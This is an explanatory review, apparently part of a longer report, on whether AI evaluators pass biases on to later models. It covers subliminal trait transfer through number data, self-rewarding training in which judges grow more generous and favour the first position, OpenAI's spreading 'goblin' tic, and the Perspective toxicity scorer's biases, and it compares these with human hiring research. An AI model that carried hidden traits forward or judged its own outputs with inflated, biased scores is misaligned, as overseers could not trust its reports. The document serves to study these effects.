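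In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. When the teacher favored wolves, the student's answers mentioned wolves 1% of the time at rank 1, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing, as in the owl experiment. They found no effect in Llama 3.1.

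Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt that would make a model most likely to produce a given set of numbers. In 18 of 20 attempts, the search found a prompt that named the teacher's favourite animal. It sometimes succeeded even with numbers that had not changed the student's behaviour, so in those cases the trait was present in the data but the usual training had failed to transmit it. When Hu and colleagues trained only the table that turns words into numbers for the model, or added meaningless tokens to the system prompt, some previously unaffected models acquired the preference.

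The usual form of LoRA may not be essential, but the training method clearly matters. Traits are more likely to pass to a new version fine-tuned from the same base than to a new model pretrained from scratch, because the effect is most consistent when teacher and student share a starting point.

A trait can also change as it passes from one model to the next. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers one of 30 preferences within a category, such as colours or cities, and measured how the student's probability for each of the 30 changed. In 75% of 900 cases, some other preference rose more in the student than the teacher's own did. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. Vo's team counted only owls, so they would have missed a drift towards other birds.

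### A bias that nobody planted

Planted traits may behave differently from biases that a model already has. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tracked an existing link between gender and occupation. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions, then had it write new biographies for five further rounds of training. In some chains it completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens, and in others it wrote from three human examples. Each round either continued from the latest model or restarted.

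They tested every model on real biographies, asking it to choose between two related professions, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, they subtracted the model's accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's. The gap score is the average of the squared differences, so a higher score means less equal treatment.

| Round | Continued, real openings | Continued, human examples | Restarted, real openings | Restarted, human examples |
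|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 | 16.4 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 16.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 | 18.9 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that training on model-written text consistently amplifies the bias. Three of the four chains ended well above their starting point. In the fourth, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell almost all the way back. But that model's accuracy on the occupation test had also dropped from 80% to 72%, and its score on a broad multiple-choice exam had fallen to about the level of guessing. The smaller gap may therefore reflect a general loss of ability rather than fairer judgement.

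The scores fluctuate too much to show whether growth was speeding up. A separate measure of gender stereotypes is clearer. With continued training on completed biographies, it rose in every round, from 0.51 to 1.02, but the increases did not get larger. With restarts, it rose to 0.66 in the first round, then roughly levelled off and was still 0.66 in the fifth.

Developers who tracked only perplexity could miss such a change. In the continued chain that used real openings, perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 while the gender gap widened. The researchers measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so the improvement partly means that the model's own writing became easier for it to predict.

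### When the judge is the student

Unlike in these chains, the evaluator in self-rewarding models changes from one generation to the next, because the same model writes the answers and judges them. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of five, three times. Preference training on the best and worst answers produced the next model, which took over both the writing and the judging.

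| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| Second | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| Third | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The models improved as writers and, slightly, as judges. Their answers also more than doubled in length. The second model added 460 characters and the third another 1,000, as would happen if the growth compounded. But the last round trained on 6,942 pairs of answers, up from 3,964 in the round before, so more training may explain the larger jump. GPT-4 judged the writing, and AI judges often favour long answers, which may have inflated the gains. In a small blind test, though, the researchers also preferred the later models, which suggests that some of the improvement was real.

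*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a more direct way to train the judge. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote answers, scored them, and compared pairs of its own judgements to decide which was more accurate. Preference training used the winning answers and the winning judgements.

This experiment produced the clearest evidence that an evaluator's own biases can grow. When two judgements gave different scores, the model initially preferred the more generous one 63% of the time, rising to 98% after one round of training. Its rate of choosing whichever judgement came first also rose, from 44% to 68%. The average score it gave to a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five, which left little room to distinguish good answers from excellent ones. The researchers trained the judge for only two of the four rounds, and attributed the lack of further progress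 to its bias towards the first position.

The same model still became better at answering. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4% over the four rounds. Its answers hardly grew longer, because the researchers had added a rule to limit length. Among answers with similarly high scores, they trained towards the shortest, and among those with similarly low scores, they trained away from the longest. The researchers' rule controlled the length bias they had anticipated, but biases in the judging grew.

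Self-rewarding training, in which a model judges its own outputs, often stops working after a few rounds. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports that the win rate of a Llama 3 model trained this way rose from 20.3% to 21.8%, then fell to 16.9%. Every round used the same prompts, which may have contributed to the drop.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had models compare individual steps of a mathematical solution instead of scoring the whole answer. Their 72-billion-parameter model's average score on six tests rose from 55.9% to 60.6% over three rounds of self-rewarding. With whole-answer scoring, a similar model rose from 57.1% to 58.7%, then fell to 55.8%. Almost all of that fall came from about six questions in two short competitions, so it is weak evidence of decline. The step-by-step judge had also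 learned from examples that a stronger OpenAI model helped to write.

Using a judge outside the model can avoid some of these problems. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model wrote its own programming tasks, and a code interpreter ran them to get the correct answers. The original model solved none of the 889 questions on a separate exam. Three independent chains solved 31 to 38 after one generation, 49 to 63 after two and 59 to 83 after three. In the third generation, the chains together gained 103 correct answers but lost 66 earlier ones. Earlier versions of the experiment measured progress with questions from the training loop itself, and most of the apparent gain did not carry over to questions asked in a neutral way.

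### How much the starting model matters

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, proved that a poor starting model matters less with each round. In their mathematical version, the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. They describe the starting model by

κ₀ = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the model's favourite answer)

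A model that gives its favourite answer a 50% chance on every prompt has a κ₀ of 2. At 1%, κ₀ is 100. After T rounds, the chance that the model still lacks confidence in its favourite answer is at most proportional to

(1/√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

where n is the number of training examples per round and c is the lowest probability that any favourite answer has during the process. Only the second term in the brackets depends on the starting model. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.01, that term is 121 times smaller after five rounds than after one.

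However, the starting model's uncertainty fades while its mistakes do not. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. With a penalty of strength 1 for departing from the previous model, each ideal round squares the odds. The wrong answer's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. Its log-odds double every round, so a is 2.

Fu and colleagues suggest that their result protects against a flawed model amplifying its own biases, but it does so only if the answers the model favours are already right. The self-rewarding models in the experiments gave written scores instead of using the probabilities they assigned to their answers, so they could sometimes prefer an answer that they rarely produced. This gives them a chance to correct a mistake that the theoretical version would entrench.

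### Which experiments replace the evaluator

| Experiment | What selects the training material | Does the evaluator change? | Where each generation starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, imitation | Nothing | No evaluator | Usually the original model |
| Roe and colleagues, preferences | A rule that the latest model wins | No | Original or latest model |
| Vo and colleagues | A filter for numbers | No | Original model |
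| Proskurina and colleagues | Nothing | No evaluator | Original or latest model |
| Guo and colleagues, graded condition | One larger model | No | Original model |
| Yuan and colleagues | The current model | Yes | Latest model |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | The current model | Yes | Latest model |
| Zhang and colleagues | The current model | Yes | Latest model |

The theorem by Yi and colleagues gives a reason to expect errors to level off when the evaluator is fixed. The self-rewarding experiments replace the evaluator each generation, but the new model starts from the old one's parameters. They therefore cannot show whether a growing bias comes from the new evaluator's preferences or from continued training of the same network.

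None of the experiments in the table combined a changing evaluator with a new start, as a laboratory does when it pretrains each model from scratch and has the previous model grade it. Researchers could test this by giving one evaluator a particular preference, training a fresh model on its rankings, and then having that model rank answers for the next. Comparing this with a second chain, in which the first evaluator ranks the answers for every model, would show how much replacing the evaluator adds. The effect might be small, since Li and colleagues found that a teacher passed on much less of its style by ranking answers than by writing them.

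## Two cases from systems in use: OpenAI's goblins and the Perspective toxicity scorer

The researchers who deliberately trained a preference for owls or a mystical tone into their models knew what to measure. The developers of a commercial model have to notice an unwanted trait before they can trace it, and by then the next model may already be in training. This happened at OpenAI, whose models began using the word "goblin" unusually often. People also found errors in Perspective, a toxicity scorer that AI researchers used both to filter training text and to grade models, but they could not have detected those errors from its scores alone.

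### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to count those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming at the time.

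The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation linked them to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. OpenAI had prompted the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor when using this personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

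OpenAI had trained its models for the Nerdy personality with a dedicated reward signal. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare a model's answers to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward scored the answers with these words higher.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks lead to both goblins and high scores. The goblin answers may still have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was meant to encourage. The word would spread even if the reward favored only that playfulness, because training strengthens whatever tends to accompany a high score.

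The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked both settings during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if mentions had tripled from 3 to 9 per 100 answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 3 to almost 9 per 10,000 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

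It also described a loop that could strengthen the habit further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes even more comfortable using the word.

Reusing answers in this way can also pass the habit of using the word to a later model. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, but most uses of "frog" were justified.

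### What OpenAI removed, and when

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered training data that contained creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

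OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for a unicorn drawn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin.

For Codex, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or any other creature unless the user's question clearly called for it. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, quoted the instruction on 28 April, a day before OpenAI published its explanation. The instruction appears twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*. Such an instruction suppresses a habit without changing the model's parameters,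 and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete it.

The next model, GPT-5.6, came out in July. According to *一夜之间，GPT-5.6来了，Codex没了，Claude急了* (2026), a report on the launch by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, OpenAI's researchers said they had fixed the problem and that the model would now mention goblins in moderation, where they were cute or appropriate. The report gives no counts of goblin mentions, so the evidence for the fix is the researchers' own statement.

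### What the goblin case leaves open

OpenAI does not say what produced the Nerdy reward. Bogdanovici asks in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* whether it came from a reward model, a model acting as judge or human preferences. OpenAI has worked with both a trained reward model and a reasoning model that judges answers against written criteria, according to a post on its alignment blog.

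The source of the reward affects what the case can show about AI evaluators. If a language model did the grading, the goblins may have begun as a quirk of that model, but if the reward came from people's choices, they may have begun as a human taste that training exaggerated.

It is also unclear why GPT-5.5 was worse than GPT-5.4. The fine-tuning examples could have passed the habit on, but OpenAI may also have trained GPT-5.5 with the faulty reward, which it had not yet identified when training began. OpenAI gives no count of the goblin examples and does not report training a comparison model without them. Roe and colleagues found that imitation alone seldom strengthened a trait, which is a reason to suspect that the reward caused much of the increase.

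In the earlier equation, recycled examples contribute to a, the share passed on, and a faulty reward adds to c, the new bias. A reward that keeps adding goblins can produce a rise over several models even if a is well below 1. Testing for compounding would require comparable rates for each model, but OpenAI's text gives mostly relative figures. A rise of 175% means there were 2.75 times as many goblins as before, but the original number can't be worked out from that figure alone. OpenAI also links to a discussion among users as a sign that the habit may be older than GPT-5.1, so its starting date is uncertain.

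The goblin case is good evidence that a quirk can start with a narrow reward, spread beyond what that reward covered, and turn up in a later model's training data, but it is much weaker evidence that each model strengthened the quirk in the next.

### One scorer in three jobs

Filtering out a tic can also remove harmless text, so it mattered that OpenAI checked the mentions of frogs. Perspective made a similar mistake when it scored harmless speech from whole communities as toxic.

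Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that has scored the toxicity of short texts between 0 and 1 since 2017. It is a classifier, not a chatbot, but it has served as an evaluator as defined here. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, many of them from newspapers and other publishers that moderate readers' comments. Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 18 were critiques, 83 tested Perspective or compared it with rival classifiers, and 50 used it to study online discussion. Another 29 used it to filter text for training language models, and 61 used it to evaluate such models.

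Google and DeepMind both reported scoring pretraining text with Perspective and removing what it flagged. Researchers also used its scores to label data for RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings for testing whether a model continues them offensively, and for DExperts, a method of steering a model away from toxic language. They then used Perspective to evaluate the resulting models, either directly or through tests labelled with its scores. Researchers often counted a text as toxic if it scored above a cut-off such as 0.7, which they chose case by case and did not always report.

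### What Perspective got wrong

Jigsaw's early tests showed that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they named an identity. Later research, which Hartmann and colleagues summarise, found that Perspective too often flagged African-American English, writing by and about LGBTQIA+ people, and slurs that the people they once targeted now use among themselves. It also missed much hate against marginalised groups, especially when the insult was implied.

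Perspective's scores also varied with language. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. With a cut-off of 0.7, a filter would delete the English insult and keep the Hindi one. When Gervais and colleagues (2025) compared Perspective with human judgements of incivility in tweets from the US Congress, its F1 score was at most 0.33 at any cut-off. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are uncivil with the share of uncivil texts that are flagged, and a perfect tool scores 1. Researchers had been using Perspective to detect incivility, although it was built to detect something slightly different.

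Part of the problem was that Perspective was designed to score each text alone, without knowing who was speaking to whom, so a slur got the same score whether it came from a friend or a stranger. Jigsaw publicly defined toxic comments as those that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave a discussion. But the instructions for the people who labelled its training data let them mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. Jigsaw did not document who these people were, so outsiders can measure the bias against a dialect but can't tell whether it came from the labellers, their instructions or the texts they saw.

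### Why the scores did not show it

When one tool does both the filtering and the grading, the grading doesn't reveal the tool's errors. As an invented example, suppose a collection contains 1,000 harmless posts in African-American English, of which the scorer wrongly flags 200. It also contains 100 veiled insults, of which the scorer misses 60. The filter deletes the 200 harmless posts and 40 of the insults. If the same scorer then checks the 860 posts that remain, it finds no toxicity. A careful human reader would count 260 mistakes, made up of the 200 harmless posts that were deleted and the 60 insults that were kept.

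A model that learns from those 860 posts will tend to write like them, so it will also get a good toxicity score. It may understand the dialect less well because it has seen less of it, but a toxicity score does not measure that. Hartmann and colleagues, citing Xu and colleagues (2021), write that filtering with Perspective disproportionately removed these communities' language and left models worse at understanding and producing it.

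Perspective's standard also changed as Jigsaw retrained the scorer from time to time without numbering the versions. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on the toxicity test in HELM, a large public comparison of models. One model could therefore look safer than another because someone had tested it later.

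Hartmann and colleagues show that the same tool filtered, labelled and graded, and that it made systematic errors. They call the result amplification rather than correction, which goes further than their evidence. They acknowledge that their case for a self-reinforcing loop is qualitative, and no experiment they cite follows one error from the filter through a trained model to its grade, or measures whether the error grew on the way. They also don't report that Perspective learned from the models it graded. That makes it more like the fixed evaluator in the theorem by Yi and colleagues, which passes on no more than its own bias.

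They also warn that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it. Closed competitors may be worse.

### Finding an error and removing it

The goblins did not show up in OpenAI's measurements either. No test score dropped, and the reward that caused the problem gave them high scores. People noticed the word because it looked out of place, and once someone asked for a count, a simple search could provide one. Bogdanovici argues that this is why OpenAI found the goblins at all. A reward that made answers a little too confident, as some reward models do, would leave no odd word to search for.

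Users had less chance of catching Perspective's errors. Someone who writes to a chatbot in African-American English and gets a clumsy reply can't see the posts that a filter deleted years earlier. The people who did find the errors had to check Perspective's scores against another standard, such as test sentences they had written, human labels or the same insult in two languages.

Researchers' use of Perspective kept spreading even after Jigsaw published the problem with identity terms in 2018 and later ran a public competition to reduce it. The tool was free, fast and backed by Google, and anyone who switched to another scorer could no longer compare their results with earlier papers. The alternatives were not obviously better, since Perspective did poorly at detecting hate speech in realistic tests but still beat the academic classifiers. OpenAI could remove the cause of the goblins within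 months because it controlled the reward, the training data and the model. Perspective's users controlled only the models they built, and could not inspect or repair the scorer.

Replacing the scorer may not remove its errors. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, learned from data from three public competitions that Jigsaw ran, so it inherited Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, and that it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. Tests that look independent can have the same origin. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the human labels in toxicity benchmarks usually follow the annotation scheme behind Perspective's training data, so a classifier that has learned the scheme can score well even if the scheme is wrong.

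## Managers who hire people like themselves

AI laboratories have used models to judge their successors for only a few years, but companies have long promoted people who go on to hire others. Social scientists have often studied whether evaluators favour people like themselves. It is harder to test whether that favouritism grows as each group of recruits takes over the hiring.

### Kanter's explanation

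In her 1977 book *Men and Women of the Corporation*, the American sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter described "homosocial reproduction", in which managers fill posts with people socially like themselves. Her evidence came from one multinational company, which she called Indsco. She chose it for its size and influence and because it claimed to be socially conscious, according to *Rosabeth Moss Kanter* (Brewis and Pecis, 2019).

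*Race, Gender, and Workplace Power* (Elliott and Smith, 2004) summarises her argument. In senior jobs it is often unclear what counts as good performance, or which decisions led to it. People in these jobs also depend on one another and have to communicate quickly about uncertain matters. Senior managers therefore look for people from a similar background, whom they find easier to trust and communicate with. The people they promote face the same uncertainty and choose in the same way, so the top of the company keeps its social make-up from one generation of workers to the next.

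If Kanter is right, managers are likely to favour people like themselves most where performance is hardest to measure. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI judges, whose favouritism was weakest on questions with definite answers.

Kanter also saw that the women at Indsco generally preferred men as bosses, so likeness did not explain every preference there. She explained this as a wish to work for someone likely to succeed, since men had better access to opportunities. She also argued that people in a small minority, around 15% of a group, attract extra scrutiny and may respond by adopting the majority's ways. Women who advanced this way might later hire much as the men had.

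Elliott and Smith caution that ethnographic research like Kanter's comes from a few selected cases. Later researchers also found that men in a small minority do not suffer the same effects, so being few in number cannot by itself explain what happened to the women at Indsco.

### Cultural matching in elite firms

To study how evaluators judge in practice how similar candidates are to them, the sociologist Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people who helped hire graduates at elite American investment banks, law firms and management consultancies, 40 from each industry, for *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (Rivera, 2012). She also spent nine months observing one firm's recruiting department. The American Sociological Association gives these details in *Employers often more interested in hiring potential playmates than the very best* (2012).

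More than half of the evaluators ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion at the interview stage. At law firms, over 70% did, according to Chief Learning Officer's *Playmates vs. Professionals*. Fit meant being similar to the firm's employees in leisure pursuits, background and self-presentation. Rivera compared the process to choosing friends or romantic partners. Evaluators looked for shared activities, a similar education and a "spark".

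The firms required a baseline of skill, then used fit to help decide between the candidates who had it. The evaluators were mostly white, Ivy League-educated and from the upper or upper-middle class, and they favoured the extracurricular activities of people like themselves. Less affluent students are more likely to believe that classroom results matter most, so they may spend less time on the sports and music that impress these evaluators. Favouring those activities could therefore screen out poorer candidates even if a firm never asked about money.

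Rivera expects fit to matter less in highly technical jobs, such as neurosurgery, and where interviews are more structured, which agrees with Kanter's emphasis on uncertainty. Uncertainty about how to judge fit is common. According to Rivera's slides for *Guess Who Doesn’t Fit in at Work?*, 82% of managers worldwide call fit one of the most important qualities in a new employee, but only a third say their company has concrete tools for measuring it.

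Hiring for fit is also common outside elite firms. For *Hiring as Cultural Gatekeeping into Occupational Communities*, Hora interviewed employers at 42 manufacturing companies in Wisconsin and found that 74% hired for fit. However, Hora's working paper on the same research reports that these employers compared applicants with the personalities of existing staff and the norms of the trade, rather than with the interviewer's own preferences. If the whole group shares the standard, replacing one interviewer may change little.

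Interviews and observation can show what evaluators value, but not whether an otherwise identical candidate with different hobbies would have got the job.

### Tests on law firms and workplaces

*Class and Gender in Hiring for Elite Jobs*, in Contexts, describes an experiment by Rivera and András Tilcsik that came closer. They sent 316 law offices fictitious résumés for summer jobs, varying the signs of social class and gender. The offices invited 16% of the higher-class men to take the next step, compared with about 6% of the lower-class women. This is strong evidence of a preference, but an office's reply does not show whether the person who read the résumé resembled the applicant.

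The same limit applies to a larger study by the sociologist Elizabeth Gorman, described in the University of Virginia School of Law's *Gender Influences Law Firm Hiring, Promotion, Sociology Professor Says*. Gorman classified the hiring criteria of 887 law firms as stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral. She counted initiative and willingness to take responsibility as masculine, and friendliness and cooperativeness as feminine. She identified each firm's new lawyers by comparing legal directories from 1994 and 1995. Firms with more masculine criteria hired fewer women. Partners of either sex could produce this result by applying such criteria faithfully.

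Using survey data on white, black and Latino men and women, Elliott and Smith found that most groups gained authority at work under superiors like themselves, a pattern called homosocial reproduction. White men benefited most because they had the most opportunities to do this. So even if every group favours its own to a similar degree, the group that already holds most of the senior posts will gain the most.

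They also tested whether inequality increases with rank, and explained why a smaller share of minorities at higher ranks is not enough to prove it. In their example, a firm has 30 white and 30 black male workers, 20 white and 8 black supervisors, and 10 white and 2 black managers. The black share falls from 50% to 29% to 17% up the hierarchy, but white men's relative advantage in promotion shrinks from 2.5 to 1 at the first step to 2 to 1 at the second. If the firm had 20 white managers instead of 10, the advantage at the second step would be 4 to 1.

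By this stricter test, Elliott and Smith found that inequality relative to white men increased at higher levels for all the other groups. Direct discrimination seemed to be the cause only for black women. An earlier analysis by Baxter and Wright had found no such increase for American women.

Likeness can also affect who gets help before anyone makes a hiring decision. McGuire, cited by Elliott and Smith, surveyed more than a thousand employees in financial services. Black and white women received less work-related help than white men did, even when they had ties to the same types of senior colleague. Smith reviewed the wider research in *Race, Gender, and Authority in the Workplace* and considered elites' tendency to choose people like themselves one of the most promising explanations for persistent gaps in authority.

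Surveys can't rule out that men work under male bosses because both chose the same occupation, rather than because the bosses favoured them. The surest way to separate these explanations is to assign evaluators at random.

### Randomly chosen committees in Italy and Spain

*Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?* (Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva, 2017) analysed about 100,000 applications and 8,000 evaluators in Italy and Spain, where academics had to pass a national evaluation before becoming associate or full professors. A lottery selected each committee from the eligible professors in the field, so chance decided how many women were on it.

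| | Italy, 2012–2014 | Spain, 2002–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee members | 5 | 7 |
| Men who qualified | 38% | 12% |
| Women's disadvantage in the same evaluation | 2.8 points | 2.2 points |
| Disadvantage after controls for research record and other traits | 1.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Effect of one more woman evaluator on the disadvantage (95% range) | +0.4 to +3.3 points | −0.5 to +1 point |

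Adding a woman to the committee increased women's disadvantage in Italy and hardly changed it in Spain. It should have reduced that disadvantage if evaluators favoured their own sex. Committees with more women also didn't select better candidates, judged by their earlier research or, in Spain, by their research over the next five years.

About 300,000 individual votes from Italy help explain this. On mixed committees, women rated female candidates slightly higher than their male colleagues did, but the difference could have been chance. Men became harsher towards female candidates once a woman joined the committee. Bagues and colleagues suggest that her presence may have made the men feel less need to guard against bias, or more conscious of being men.

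Likeness did matter in other ways, but an evaluator's gender was a poor predictor of them. Evaluators preferred candidates whose research resembled their own, and committees favoured candidates who had professional connections to their members. Neither preference gave one sex much of an advantage, because men and women within a field worked on fairly similar subjects and few candidates had a connection on a national committee.

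Alternatively, the women and men on the committees may have learned the same standards. Bagues and colleagues point out that both had made their careers in male-dominated universities. Every woman on a committee had won the approval of earlier evaluators, so her votes might resemble theirs, much as AI evaluators from different companies share a preference for machine-written text. The small remaining gap between male and female candidates is also consistent with the evaluators having little gender bias.

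The results don't cover committees with a female majority, because only 8% of the committees in Italy and 6% in Spain had one. In earlier research, mostly on small samples, some evaluators favoured their own sex, some favoured the other and some favoured neither. In an earlier study of the Spanish judiciary by Bagues and Esteve-Volart, women were less likely to succeed when they were randomly assigned to a committee that included a woman.

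### Whether favouritism grows over successive cohorts

Managers can strongly favour applicants like themselves without making their group more dominant. Suppose 60% of a company's managers belong to group A and 40% to group B, while applicants are equally able and split evenly between the groups. Each cohort of recruits replaces all the previous managers. The table gives group A's share of managers under four hiring rules.

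| Cohort | Each manager picks own group 70% of the time | Each manager always picks own group | Panels of three vote, each member for own group | Every manager picks group A 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 54% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| 2 | 52% | 60% | 72% | 70% |
| 3 | 51% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 90% | 70% |

In the first column, group A's advantage fades because managers from group B also favour their own group, and managers in each cohort sometimes hire from the other group. If bias is measured as the distance of group A's share from 50%, a in the earlier equation is 0.4. When managers always hire from their own group, a is 1 and the imbalance persists. The imbalance grows only when panels make the hiring decisions, because the larger group usually outvotes the smaller one.

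In the last column, managers from every group share the same taste. Group A's share rises once and then stays level, and changing who does the hiring makes no difference. The women at Indsco who preferred male bosses are a better example of this case than of homosocial reproduction.

Real companies differ from all four rules because old managers stay for years and applicants may stop applying where they see no chance. Voting rules also affect who gets hired. Italy's committees needed four of five votes to approve a candidate, so two members could block the majority's favourites, but the rule did not help them get their own candidates approved. The committees were unanimous in 86% of their decisions.

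There is little evidence from real cohorts. Rivera, Gorman, and Bagues and colleagues all examined how evaluators chose people, but none followed those people until they became evaluators themselves. Bagues and colleagues tracked successful Spanish candidates for five years, but recorded their research and further promotions, not how they later voted.

Comparing older and younger employees can make past discrimination look current. Suppose women made up 10% of a company's hires until 2000 and 50% afterwards, and that employees take 25 years to reach the board. In 2020 the board could still be 90% male, although the company had stopped favouring men two decades earlier. Morgan, whose 1998 research Elliott and Smith discuss, compared several cohorts of engineers in a 1992 survey. She concluded that the wider pay gaps late in women's careers mostly reflected the lasting effects of past inequality.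 Other researchers disputed her analysis, and Cotter and colleagues found that women's wages fell further behind white men's as their careers went on.

Time does not always remove the imbalance either. Bagues and colleagues note that women's share of faculty posts remained low in most academic disciplines even after decades of better recruitment of female students. A stable bias, slow turnover, and women leaving or not applying for other reasons could each contribute to this, so it isn't evidence that evaluators' favouritism grew.

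### What formal rules and accountability changed

The longest record comes from Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev, who followed more than 800 American companies from 1971 to 2015. In *Retooling Career Systems to Fight Workplace Bias*, they compare the make-up of management before and after companies introduced various programmes, controlling for the local and industry workforce, the company's other employees and its other policies. The data cover several cohorts of managers but do not include who hired whom.

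The table shows the statistically significant changes in each group's share of management. Employee resource groups are staff networks, such as those for women or Black employees.

| Group | Training on discrimination law | Targeted recruitment | Targeted recruitment with employee resource groups | Formal mentoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | −12% | +6% | – | – |
| Black men | −5% | +11% | +23% | – |
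| Black women | −14% | +10% | +22% | +15% |
| Hispanic men | – | – | +9% | +7% |
| Hispanic women | – | +4% | +15% | +17% |
| Asian-American men | −7% | +8% | +12% | +14% |
| Asian-American women | −5% | +7% | +21% | +17% |

These are relative changes. If Black women held 3% of a company's management posts, a 10% increase would bring them to 3.3%.

Warning managers about their biases and the law made matters worse, perhaps because people resent attempts to control them. Programmes that changed whom managers met worked better. In targeted recruitment, companies send managers to colleges and professional associations the companies used to overlook. A manager who finds a recruit there has a personal stake in that person's success. Formal mentoring gives newcomers a senior ally, which white men more often find on their own. When Sun Microsystems opened such a programme to everyone, women and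 people of colour signed up in large numbers, while white men more often declined.

Contact may also change evaluators' tastes. Dobbin and Kalev cite a survey of white American soldiers in the Second World War, when the army added Black platoons to some white companies. In companies without a Black platoon, 62% of white soldiers said they would strongly dislike having one, compared with 7% in companies that had one. Such a change would weaken favouritism from one cohort to the next. But Dobbin and Kalev cannot tell whether their programmes worked by reducing bias or by bringing in and training more candidates. Contact can also have the opposite effect, as it did in the Italian committees.

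According to Dobbin and Kalev, training can work better when someone, such as a diversity manager or task force, is responsible for results. Telling managers that their workplace is already fair can make them less likely to restrain their own biases, as happened to people in experiments by Castilla and Benard.

Formal criteria give evaluators a basis for judging candidates other than similarity to themselves. In Italy, an independent agency published three measures of each candidate's research output and compared them with those of professors at the level the candidate sought. Committees set their own standards but had to consider these figures. Candidates above the median on all three measures succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 4% for those below it on all three. Italy also published the evaluators' individual reports. Strong candidates would probably have done well without these rules,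 so nobody can tell how much difference the rules made without a comparison group.

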